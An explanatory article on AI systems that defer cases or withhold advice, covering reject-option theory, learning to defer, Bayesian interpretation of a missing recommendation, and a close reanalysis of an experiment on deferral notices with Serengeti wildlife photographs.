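# Telling decision-makers that an AI deferred a case or withheld its advice

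## How an AI hands over a case and what the person can be told

Many AI systems sort cases into categories, such as whether a photograph contains an animal, a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or a post breaks a platform's rules. Designers can let a system leave a case unanswered when its output looks unreliable, either by passing the case to a person or by withholding advice from a person who normally sees it. Researchers study these arrangements under names such as selective prediction, the reject option and learning to defer, and most of their work concerns which cases the system should leave unanswered. A smaller body of work examines whether people decide better when they are told that the AI left a case to them, and what they conclude when they are told nothing.

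### Scores, thresholds and the reject option

A classifier usually produces a confidence score along with its answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe this score as a measure, between 0 and 1, of how likely the answer is to be correct. The designer picks a threshold, and the model answers only when the score exceeds it. The deferral rate is the share of cases the model leaves unanswered. A higher threshold usually makes the model's answers more accurate but leaves more cases for people to decide. Answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten only if the model is well calibrated.

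The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a simple form of deferral. Each year it receives more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses, according to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, and each description needs several codes. If a sanitation worker slips on a wet gym floor and breaks an arm, the record needs separate codes for the occupation, the fracture, the arm and so on. Software assigns a code when its estimated probability is above a threshold, and otherwise the bureau uses a human coder's answer. The software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and an estimated 91% in 2018, according to Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. The deferral rate for occupation codes therefore fell from 74% to an estimated 9%.

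For a yes-or-no question, a single score can run from "almost certainly no" to "almost certainly yes", with uncertain cases in the middle. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used two thresholds for wildlife photographs and deferred the images that scored between them. They chose a deferral rate of 1%, or about 50 images from a memory card of 5,000.

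The theory goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between.

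*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts a model's refusals by why the model might fail. In an ambiguity rejection, the model cannot tell which of the possible answers is right, perhaps because the categories overlap or because the data lack a deciding detail. In a novelty rejection, the case looks unlike anything in the training data, such as a patient younger than any in that data. Neither kind implies that a person will find the case hard, and a paediatrician may have no trouble with the young patient.

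Chow's fixed cost c is the same whoever receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced it with the expected error of the particular decision-maker who receives the case, and called the result learning to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma badly when the tumour lacks pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state the ideal rule, which is to defer when the person's probability of being right on this case is at least as high as the probability that the model's best answer is right. They also provide a training objective whose optimum matches that rule.

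### Deferral and withheld advice

Two quite different working arrangements share this machinery, and the literature often uses the same words for both.

In the deferral workflow, the AI decides most cases and people see only the rest. Content moderation works roughly this way. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate software that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a further, phased shift to enforcement led by AI, with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions.

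In the withheld-advice workflow, the person decides every case, but the AI shows no recommendation on some. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, built one for hospital clinicians treating patients struggling to breathe. Their AI scored three possible causes, and the screen could show some scores and hide others. In place of a hidden score, clinicians read that "the model defers to you", although they were already responsible for every decision.

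The distinction between deferring a case and withholding advice matters for interpreting any experiment. Deferral changes which cases a person sees, even if no message accompanies them. A moderator who used to read a mix of obvious and difficult posts now reads mostly difficult ones, and might tire or concentrate harder regardless of any notice. A clinician whose AI withholds some advice still sees every patient, but she goes from a patient with advice to one without it. On Jabbour and colleagues' screen, she sees advice for one condition and not for another in the same patient.

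### What the person can be told

Suppose the AI has deferred a wildlife photograph. The reviewer's screen could show only the photograph. It could add a deferral notice, which Bondi and colleagues word as "AI model deferred". It could instead show the AI's tentative prediction, "AI model predicts no animal present", without indicating that the system's confidence in it was too low to act on. It could show both the notice and the prediction. Or it could give the reason for the deferral, such as that the image is too dark or that the camera is in a habitat missing from the training data.

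Showing a tentative prediction alone is the oddest of these options, because the prediction looks like ordinary advice but comes from a case on which the designers chose not to trust the model. Adding the deferral notice at least gives the reviewer grounds to discount it. Giving reasons is the least explored option; Ruggieri and Pugnana found little research on explaining why a model rejects or defers a case.

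A reader could take even a bare notice to mean that the case is hard, that the AI found nothing, or that people are better than the AI at cases like this one. The correct reading depends on the rule that triggered the notice. If the rule is a simple confidence threshold, the notice means only that the model's score was low. Under learning to defer, it means that the designers' estimates favour the person over the model, which can happen even on a case the model handles fairly well.

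"Not told" needs as much care as "told", because it covers at least three situations.

- **The person does not know that any AI is involved.** Volunteers who labelled photographs before anyone built a filter were in this position, and so is anyone whose old decisions a researcher later reuses as data.
- **The person knows about the AI but not that it deferred this case.** Bondi and colleagues explained the model and the idea of deferral to their participants, but did not tell them that every photograph they were about to label was a deferred one. A participant could still guess.
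- **The person faces a blank where advice usually appears.** A radiologist whose software normally marks suspicious spots opens a mammogram with no marks on it. She may read the silence as an all-clear, and how far it should move her estimate depends on what makes the software go silent.

An experimenter who reports that a notice helped has to say what it was compared with. Jabbour and colleagues compared showing clinicians their notice with having clinicians work without AI. Bondi and colleagues compared showing their notice with showing no message for that image to people who knew about the AI. A notice could easily do well on one comparison and badly on the other, because knowing that an AI is involved may already change how people work.

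### Team accuracy and the unchanged-behaviour assumption

Researchers have mostly not run such comparisons. They usually collect the AI's and people's answers to the same cases separately, then combine them afterwards. Measure describes how the bureau did this for the injury codes. A panel of experts established the correct codes for a sample of 1,000 cases. For each threshold between 0 and 100%, the bureau used the software's code where its probability was above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then checked the resulting mix against the panel's codes. With this method, researchers can use one batch of human answers to test any threshold or deferral rule without running a new experiment with people.

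The figure that comes out is team accuracy. If d is the deferral rate, A the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and H the people's accuracy on the deferred set, then

team accuracy = (1 − d) × A + d × H.

(For withheld advice, A is instead the accuracy of people who see a recommendation.) Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* that researchers working on learning to defer judge their systems by this final accuracy.

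In an invented example, the AI keeps 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 96% of them right, which is 864. People get 80% of the 100 deferred cases right, which is 80. The team gets 944 cases right, an accuracy of 94.4%. The 80% is H, which measures people's accuracy on the deferred cases only. The same people might score 95% on an ordinary mix of cases.

The 80% came from people who answered without an AI. Using it in the formula requires the unchanged-behaviour assumption, which is that people judge deferred cases as they would if no AI were involved. If the notice changed how people judge these cases, the team would score 94.9% if they improved to 85% and 93.9% if they fell to 75%.

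The overall change is only half a point in either direction because it is averaged over the 900 cases that no person touched. On the 100 deferred cases, errors go from 20 to 15 or 25. The shift can also make deferring the wrong choice. Suppose the AI would have got 78 of those 100 cases right. Handing them to people who get 80 right should then be a small gain. But if the notice lowers that to 75, the team gets 939 cases right overall, while the AI alone would have got 942.

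Research on learning to defer assumed from the start that the human decision-maker does not change. Madras and colleagues treated the decision-maker as a fixed, unknown black box, and they used simulated decision-makers in their experiments because real decision data were hard to obtain. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) lists a human "who does not learn" among the framework's defining assumptions. This is a reasonable first simplification, since a rule for choosing between two predictors needs some estimate of how good each one is, but it is much less reasonable as a forecast of what people will do once the system is running.

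*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) begins to relax part of this assumption by allowing for changes in people's accuracy over a working day. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when it worsens. But the experts in the tests are still simulated and their accuracy follows a preset curve, so they cannot react to a notice. Bondi and colleagues had already run a first experimental test of the assumption, with real people and wildlife photographs.

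### False negatives and false positives

Accuracy counts false negatives and false positives equally. A false negative is when someone misses or doesn't treat a condition or target that is present, and a false positive is when someone reports or treats one that is absent.

Suppose the 100 deferred cases in the earlier example are X-rays, 50 from patients with a disease and 50 from patients without it. Working alone, doctors miss 10 of the sick patients and raise 10 false alarms. If a notice makes them more reluctant to diagnose, they might miss 18 and raise only 2 false alarms. They still make 20 errors, so their accuracy stays at 80% and the team's at 94.4%, and an evaluation that reports only accuracy would show no effect from the notice. But the false-negative rate, the share of sick patients missed, rises from 20% to 36%. If a missed case does five times the harm of a false alarm, total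 harm rises from 60 units to 92.

Real data show trade-offs of this size. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, combined the separate readings of an AI and an emergency physician in two ways. Reporting a finding when either of them saw it caught 90.0% of the findings present and correctly cleared 90.0% of the rest. Requiring both to agree caught only 45.0% but cleared 99.5%. The study notes that a missed pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, carries far more risk than an unnecessary second look. These were simulations of independent decisions, and the study warns that automation bias or misplaced trust could change the results in practice.

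Which error matters more depends on the task. Jabbour and colleagues argue that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment for patients in respiratory failure, so they report both error rates alongside accuracy. In a wildlife filter that discards empty frames, a false negative loses the record of an animal, while a false positive means a volunteer later spends a few seconds checking an empty frame.

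## What a missing recommendation should tell a rational reader

A radiologist can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a missing recommendation should change her estimate of the risk of cancer. She needs to know how often the AI gives no recommendation on scans with cancer and on scans without it.

### Three causes of silence

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 scans, 10 show cancer, so a scan picked at random has a 1% chance of showing cancer. The AI flags 60 scans, and 6 of those show cancer. It clears 840, and 1 of those shows cancer. It withholds advice on the remaining 100 because their scores fall in the uncertain range, and 3 of those show cancer.

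If the screen shows "the AI was unsure", the reader should put the risk of cancer at 3 in 100. This notice appears on 3 of the 10 scans with cancer (30%) and on 97 of the 990 without (9.8%), so it is about three times as common when cancer is present. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting odds of 10 to 990 by that ratio gives odds of 3 to 97, or a probability of 3%.

Now suppose the designers show nothing unless the AI flags a scan. The reader can't tell the unsure scans from the cleared ones, which together number 940 and include 4 with cancer. A reader who sees a blank should therefore put the risk of cancer at 4 in 940, or about 0.43%. A blank is evidence against cancer because it appears on 40% of scans with cancer and 94.5% of scans without.

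For the same unsure scan, a reader who sees the notice should triple her estimate, while one who sees a blank screen should cut hers by more than half. The 0.43% estimate from the blank screen is correct for blank scans as a group, but it is a seventh of the correct figure for the unsure ones and more than three times the correct figure for the cleared ones.

The gap carries through to her decision. Say she notices a faint shadow of a kind four times as common in scans with cancer as in scans without. With the notice, her odds go from 3 to 97 up to 12 to 97, a risk of 11%. With the blank, they go from 4 to 936 up to 16 to 936, a risk of 1.7%. If her clinic calls patients back at 5%, one of these patients gets a second examination and the other goes home. (This treats the shadow and the AI's uncertainty as separate pieces of evidence. If the shadow is what made the AI unsure, she is counting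 it twice, and 11% is too high.)

A third possible cause of silence is that the system failed or never ran. Perhaps the server was down, or the hospital never connected the software to this scanner. We can add 200 such scans to the example, with 2 cancers among them.

| What the reader sees | Scans | Cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| "The AI was unsure" | 100 | 3 | 3% |
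| "The AI cleared this scan" | 840 | 1 | 0.12% |
| "The AI did not run" | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| A blank that means unsure or cleared | 940 | 4 | 0.43% |
| A blank that means unsure, cleared or did not run | 1,140 | 6 | 0.53% |

A failure leaves the risk at 1% only if failures happen at random. Software that rejects blurred images, or images of patients with implants, fails on a particular group of people, whose cancer rate may be higher or lower than average.

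The unsure notice should raise the radiologist's estimate of the risk here because cancer is rare, so a middling score is well above average. On a ward where 80% of patients have pneumonia, a middling score is below average, and learning that the AI was unsure should make the doctor slightly less confident of the diagnosis. If the 100 unsure scans had contained just 1 cancer, the notice would have given the radiologist no reason to change the estimate. "Unsure" can therefore mean different things in different systems, and a clinician who takes it as reassurance could leave a sick patient untreated.

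### Models that give silence a meaning

Some formal models leave this inference out. *When not to help* (2025) models when an AI should offer advice. It assumes that a person's chance of deciding correctly without advice depends only on the task. The person therefore learns nothing from a missing recommendation, which is the unchanged-behaviour assumption again.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) distinguish what a person would decide if no algorithm existed from the "active decision", which is what the same person decides when an algorithm exists but makes no recommendation on the case. The two can differ because the missing recommendation may itself be a signal, whose meaning depends on the whole rule by which the algorithm gives or withholds advice. When they derive good recommendation rules, McLaughlin and Spiess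 assume that active decisions are on average no worse than unassisted ones. That assumption is fair for a rational reader, but much less safe for one who takes a missing recommendation as an all-clear when the algorithm was unsure.

They also ran an experiment in which a missing recommendation was very informative. In it, 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants could see the role each applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications) but not the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. The algorithm had the type but not the role. Participants could consult a chart showing which combinations of role and type made a good hire. In one version, the algorithm recommended hiring type D and rejecting types A and E, and made no recommendation on types B and C. Participants saw this rule on the screen.

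Without the algorithm, a participant knew only that 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good. Among types B and C, though, every sales applicant was good and every communications applicant was bad. A missing recommendation was uninformative on its own, but a careful participant who combined it with what they already knew should have been certain whether the applicant was good.

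A perfectly rational participant in this version would have made one mistake across the 25 applicants, a score of 96%. People averaged 80.1%. In the group without an algorithm, people averaged 69.5%, and a rational person would have scored 76%. So people gained a good deal from the algorithm but left much of its information unused, although the 80.1% covers all 25 applicants and does not show how people did on the ones without a recommendation. Many also had trouble understanding the rule. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how it worked.

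### Why a designer might withhold a useful score

A rational reader never loses by getting more information, so hiding a score from her cannot help her. The case for withholding must rest on some way people depart from that ideal. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose one in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, where a recommendation changes both what a decision-maker believes and how much she loses from a mistake.

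Their running case is a judge who must either jail a defendant or release him on bail. Jailing someone who would have behaved costs c₁, and releasing someone who offends or fails to appear costs c₂. A judge who cares only about those costs releases the defendant when his risk is at most

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now an algorithm recommends jail. If she releases him anyway and he offends, she faces an extra penalty Δ for having gone against the advice. Her threshold drops to

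c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If both errors cost 1 and Δ is also 1, the risk above which she jails a defendant drops from one half to one third. She will now jail a man whose risk she puts at 40% after taking full account of the algorithm's information, even though release is the better choice under the original costs.

The extra penalty could come from institutions. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice, and a manager whose new employee does badly will find it harder to justify the hire if the algorithm advised against it. These pressures are often stronger for one type of error than the other, since nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The penalty could also be psychological. In prospect theory, the standard behavioural account of choice under risk, people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more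 heavily than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ equals the ordinary cost of the error, as in the example.

This matters most when a judge could easily be wrong either way, because she may then decide the case out of fear of the penalty. It doesn't matter when she is certain of the outcome, since she expects no mistake and so no penalty. In bad enough conditions, people who get recommendations do worse than people who get none.

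McLaughlin and Spiess first consider adding a neutral "don't know" to the algorithm's two recommendations. Suppose the judge's private information is a number H and the algorithm's is a number M, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends exactly when H + M is at least 1. For a judge who faces no extra penalty for ignoring a recommendation, the most informative design is to recommend release when M is below 1/3, jail when it is above 2/3, and neither in between. If both kinds of error are equally costly, she errs in 25% of cases when deciding alone, 12.5% with two recommendations, and 8.3% with the neutral option added. The rate falls because she learns from "don't know" that M lies in the middle third. A judge who fears the penalty also benefits because the neutral message contains no recommendation she could be blamed for ignoring.

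Hiding a score is harder to justify, because it takes information away. In a second example, the chance that the defendant offends is (M + H)/2, and either error carries a loss of 1. The algorithm displays the risk it can estimate, (1 + 2M)/4, which ranges from 25% to 75%. The best policy is to release whenever M + H is at most 1. A judge with no extra penalty can work out M from the displayed score and follow this policy exactly.

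A judge with a Δ of 1 departs from that policy whenever the score is above 50%, because she treats such a score as advice to jail. At a score of 55%, M is 0.6 and she should release defendants with H up to 0.4, but she releases only those with H up to about 0.07.

Suppose the algorithm now withholds the score whenever M is within some distance of one half. The judge knows this rule, so she treats a missing score as a risk of 50%, the average within the band. At 50% neither action counts as going against advice, so the penalty disappears and she releases whenever H is at most one half. Withholding the score removes the distortion when M is above one half, but when M is below one half there was no distortion, so she only loses information.

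When the band of withheld scores is narrow, the gain from removing distortion exceeds the loss from withholding information, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out. To put numbers on their example, suppose Δ is 1 and the algorithm withholds scores between 45% and 55%, which covers one case in five. Averaged over all cases, with a wrong decision counted as a loss of 1, withholding removes 0.0056 of loss from distortion and adds 0.0003 from lost information. The balance shifts as the band widens, because a judge who knows only that M is between 0.1 and 0.9 can make larger errors than one who knows only that it is near one half. Withholding every score between 30% and 70% removes 0.015 of loss from distortion but adds 0.021 from lost information.

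All of this depends on the judge reading the missing score as 50%. If she read it as the lowest possible score, 25%, she would release everyone in the band. With the narrow band, that mistake would increase her expected loss by 0.025, more than four times the amount by which withholding reduced it. The model assumes that people interpret recommendations correctly, and the paper lists misinterpretation as a possible extension. The paper also warns that a withheld score may still carry the penalty if it signals an especially high or low risk. In the mammogram example, a reader told that the AI was unsure learns that the risk has tripled, and she might well fear blame for clearing that scan.

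### Silence from a seller and silence from an unsure AI

Economists have studied for decades what silence means when one side knows something and can choose whether to reveal it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may stay silent but may not lie. Suppose he leaves a box unlabelled. If it held three apples, he could have written "at least three" and charged more. The same reasoning rules out every other positive number, so the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, a box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits what the seller has disclosed, and the seller, knowing this, discloses everything.

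Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that any missing information is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

People in laboratory experiments often fall short of the rational reader. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to share it with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since they withheld information in line with how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. A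 column on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

When an unsure AI withholds its advice, a radiologist should assume the average risk of the cases on which it gives none, which is 3%. The seller of apples hides a low number because he profits from the buyer's ignorance. An AI gains nothing by withholding a middling score, so extreme scepticism, which assumes the worst case, would be a mistake. A radiologist who applied Grossman's logic to the 100 unsure scans would treat all of them as cancer and be wrong about 97.

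Grossman also explicitly assumes that buyers know the seller knows how many apples are in the box. An unsure AI does not meet this condition because it has no firm answer to reveal. The argument weakens even for human sellers when buyers cannot tell whether the seller is informed, because a seller with bad news can then pass for one with no news. Milgrom assumes that buyers can detect withholding and does not examine the case where they cannot. A reader cannot detect withholding when the screen looks the same for unsure, cleared and failed scans.

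If buyers compare AI products by the accuracy of the answers they display, a vendor can raise that figure by withholding answers in more of the difficult cases. A hospital therefore has reason to doubt the advertised accuracy of a product that often withholds advice, but no reason to assume from a missing answer that a particular patient is ill.

People will probably interpret an AI's silence even less well than receivers in the experiment interpreted a sender's. Those receivers could work out what silence meant by asking why the sender would keep quiet. A radiologist can't work out from motives that the scans the AI was unsure about carry a 3% risk and the ones it cleared 0.12%. Someone has to give her those numbers, or she has to learn them from feedback, which can take years to arrive in cancer screening.

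### How much effort a missing recommendation deserves

A reader has to decide both what to conclude and how long to spend on the case. Extra time is justified when the chance that it turns a wrong decision into a right one, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the value of using that time elsewhere.

In the mammogram example, suppose that five more minutes on a scan raise the chance of finding a cancer, if there is one, by 20 percentage points. Without an AI, a radiologist would spend about 42 hours of extra reading for each additional cancer found. She would need only 14 hours on scans marked "the AI was unsure" and 350 on scans the AI cleared. If both kinds were left blank, she would need 98 hours, so a rational reader would give a blank scan less time than she would have given it without an AI. But three of the four cancers among the blank scans are on the unsure ones, which deserved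 the most time. A notice that the AI was unsure lets her shift time to those scans without increasing her total reading time.

People may also have more time for each case the AI leaves to them. When an AI decides 900 of 1,000 cases by itself, the people handling the other 100 could take ten times as long over each and work the same hours. McLaughlin and Spiess mention this as one reason to hope that people do better on cases without a recommendation than they would have with no algorithm.

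The calculation assumed that five more minutes help as much on a scan the AI was unsure about as on any other, which may be false. After a novelty rejection, the scan may be ordinary to a radiologist, in which case a careful look will help. She may even need no extra time, just as the hiring participants needed none for engineering applicants, all of whom were good. After an ambiguity rejection, if the deciding detail is missing from the image, looking longer won't help, and she should order a different test if one exists.

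In the bail example where the defendant offends exactly when H + M reaches 1, a "don't know" means that M, the algorithm's score, is between 1/3 and 2/3. A judge whose H is 0.2 can release him and one whose H is 0.8 can jail him, because no value of M in that range would change either decision. A judge whose H is 0.5 can't tell whether he will offend, and reviewing her own information again won't help. She needs to see the algorithm's exact score, which would settle the case.

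In the example where the risk is (M + H)/2, a defendant with M and H both at one half has a 50% chance of offending, even given everything the judge and the algorithm know between them. Further study of the existing evidence will not change that figure, so the sensible response is to choose the action with the lower expected harm and go on to the next case. If a missed disease does five times the harm of a false alarm, a doctor should treat at any risk above one in six, so she should treat a patient at 50% without deliberating further.

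A deferral notice that gives no reason does not distinguish these cases. Even under learning to defer, the person can't tell from it whether taking longer would help. If the notice read "the image is too dark", she would know to ask for another image, and if it read "this patient is younger than any in the training data", she would know to rely on her own reading. If it read only "the AI was unsure", she would have to guess which reason applied.

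## An experiment with wildlife photographs that the AI had deferred

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs contained an animal. For some photographs, participants were told only that the AI had deferred. They were right on 61.9% of these and on 58.4% of those with no message. This difference was the first direct evidence against the unchanged-behaviour assumption, but it is harder to interpret than it looks.

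### The photographs and the deferral rule

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras on the African savanna. Heat and wind set the cameras off so often that roughly seven frames in ten contain no animal. The researchers wanted to remove the empty frames before anyone started identifying species. Empty frames can be hard to tell from the others because an animal may be camouflaged, half out of the frame or tiny in the distance.

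A set of AI models scored each photograph, and the system deferred those that scored between two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, the researchers tested many pairs by combining volunteers' old labels with the AI's answers, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics had done with its injury codes. They picked the most accurate pair that kept the deferral rate under a cap. Their choice therefore relied on the assumption that the experiment later tested.

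On the photographs the researchers used for tuning, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have reached 99.4%. Deferring more photographs brought the combined accuracy of people and AI closer to that figure, but the researchers chose to defer 1% to limit the work. They estimated that people would then look at about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000. At ten seconds each, that is about 3 hours of work instead of 302.

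On a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the system deferred 1,297, of which 603 contained an animal. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but its tentative answers were right on only 57.7% of the ones it deferred, so the deferral rule picked out photographs on which the AI was close to guessing.

### Four messages

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They learned about camera traps, the AI and deferral, then practised on ten photographs with the AI's help. The AI was right about nine of them. Each participant then judged 80 more photographs on a scale from "Definitely no animal present" to "Definitely animal present".

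The system had deferred all 80 photographs, but participants did not know that. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with the notice, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. Because everyone saw all four conditions, the researchers could compare each person's accuracy across them. They also assigned the photographs to the conditions in four different ways and gave each participant one of these arrangements. About 50 people saw each arrangement, according to slides by the study's lead author (Bondi-Kelly, in *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*).

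Of the 80 photographs, 20 showed an animal that the AI had detected, 20 showed an animal that it had missed, 20 were empty frames that it had recognised as empty, and 20 were empty frames in which it had reported an animal. The AI was therefore right on exactly half. This balance let the researchers study how people respond to right and wrong predictions. They also report that people with the notice did significantly better than the AI alone (61.9% against 50%), but this comparison is uninformative because their choice of photographs fixed the AI's score at 50%.

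### What the notice and the prediction did

Averaged across photographs with and without a prediction, accuracy was 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. The notice's effect did not clearly depend on whether a prediction came with it (p = 0.38).

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows where the changes came from.

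| Message | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 58.4% |
| Notice | 73% | 51% | 61.9% |
| Prediction | 71% | 42% | 57% |
| Notice and prediction | 67% | 51% | 59% |

Bondi and colleagues published only some of these numbers, and the others follow from the averages they report. The split for the two rows with a notice is approximate. It assumes that accuracy was the same in both rows where the AI was wrong, which fits the researchers' description of both as being at chance. (They also give 66.3% and 50.5% as pooled figures for the two conditions without a prediction. Those average 58.4%, so they probably describe the no-message condition alone.)

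If the split is right, the notice by itself helped people only on photographs that the AI would have got right. On those it would have got wrong, people did about as well as chance, with or without the notice.

Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs also took the survey. Both did better with the notice, although the combined effect of the notice and the prediction differed slightly between them. Each expert saw 20 photographs per message, so one photograph changes an expert's score by 5 points, and results from two experts add little to the evidence.

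### Why the prediction made people less accurate

Showing the AI's prediction without a notice lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, to 41.9%, which is clearly worse than chance. It raised accuracy by only 5.1 points when the AI was right. The AI was right and wrong equally often, so showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall.

People's answers matched the AI's prediction more often when they saw it than when they saw no message. The difference, which the researchers call conformity, averaged 8 percentage points across the photographs. It was 11.6 points for judgements people were unsure of and 4.5 points for judgements they were confident in.

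The AI's predictions persuaded people who disagreed with them at almost the same rate whether the predictions were right or wrong, so the results don't necessarily mean that people were especially gullible about wrong ones. People and the AI tended to find the same photographs difficult. Where the AI was right, 66% of people's answers already matched its prediction without any message. Showing the prediction changed 15% of the remaining 34%, or 5.1 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, 51% of answers disagreed with it, and showing the prediction changed 17% of those, or 8.7 points. The predictions did net harm because people disagreed with the AI more often when it was wrong, which left more correct answers to change than incorrect ones.

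Some of these shared mistakes may be labeling errors. The cameras take pictures in bursts, and volunteers sometimes gave a whole burst one label, so a frame could be labeled as containing an animal that had already walked away. The researchers found only 3 such frames in a random sample of 400. But these frames may be more common among the AI's apparent misses, because a person and the AI could both correctly answer "no animal" and both be marked wrong.

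*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of the prediction as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen. That may be right, but participants also had a sensible reason to follow the AI. It had just been right on nine of ten practice photographs, and nobody had told them it would be right on only half of the next 80.

The table fits this explanation. When the notice appeared next to a wrong prediction, accuracy stayed at about 51% instead of falling to 42%. People seem to have discounted the prediction once they knew the AI had deferred.

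Even so, people did worse with the notice and the prediction together (59%) than with the notice alone (61.9%). The 59% is barely better than with no message, so a designer who adds the prediction to the notice could lose most of the benefit. The reason is unclear. The loss seems to fall on photographs where the AI was right, so misleading predictions can't explain it. People did no better on photographs where the AI was wrong, which counts against the idea that some took a prediction from an AI that had deferred as a reason to answer the opposite. The loss could also be chance. The case against showing an uncertain prediction is much stronger when it appears without a notice.

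The harm also depends on how often the AI is right. People gained 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong, so showing the prediction alone would have no net effect if the AI were right on 63% of the deferred photographs. In the real deferred set, the AI was right on 57.7%, so people would lose about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 in the experiment.

In a larger experiment on a different task, showing people an uncertain AI's estimate did not reduce accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI decided the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. In one version, people saw the AI's estimate for each statement they received, such as a 45% chance of being true. In another, they saw only the average for all such statements,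 57%. The whole system was 74.9% accurate in the first version and 74.7% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

The form of the message may explain part of the contrast. "AI model predicts no animal present" expresses no uncertainty, whereas "45%" shows that the AI is very unsure. The fact-checkers could also look things up, and the judgements they made without seeing the AI's estimates were only weakly correlated with those estimates. The correlation was 0.2 or less when measured separately for true and false statements.

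A pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) tested guidance from a language model in a system that defers uncertain cases to people. All the participants became more accurate with the guidance, and it helped them reach the right answer even when the model's own answer was wrong.

If a designer does show people an uncertain prediction, giving them more time to decide may reduce the harm. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that people who had more time were less anchored to the AI's prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence and told them about its confidence. This helped people reject wrong low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was about the same as under other ways of allotting time.

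### What participants could infer from a missing notice

The notice produced a 3.5-point gain over photographs with no message, so it matters a great deal what participants took "no message" to mean. The following analysis is based on the study's design, and the researchers did not test it.

The AI had deferred all 80 photographs, but participants saw a notice saying so on only 40. They knew that the AI deferred some photographs, so it was natural to conclude that it had not deferred the other 40 and that these were probably easy for it. Nothing on the screen corrected this mistake, and someone who made it might look at those photographs only briefly.

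Bondi and colleagues describe people in the no-message condition as working "by themselves without any information about the model". This is true of each photograph shown without a message, but these people had just practised with the model and were seeing its messages on most of the other photographs, unlike the volunteers who had labelled the Serengeti archive with no AI at all.

The experiment did not include people who had never heard of the AI, so its results don't establish whether the notice raised accuracy or its absence lowered it. If such people would also have scored 58.4% on these photographs, the notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points. If they would have scored 61.9%, the notice did nothing, and its absence from other photographs lowered accuracy there by 3.5 points. The results also fit a mixture of the two.

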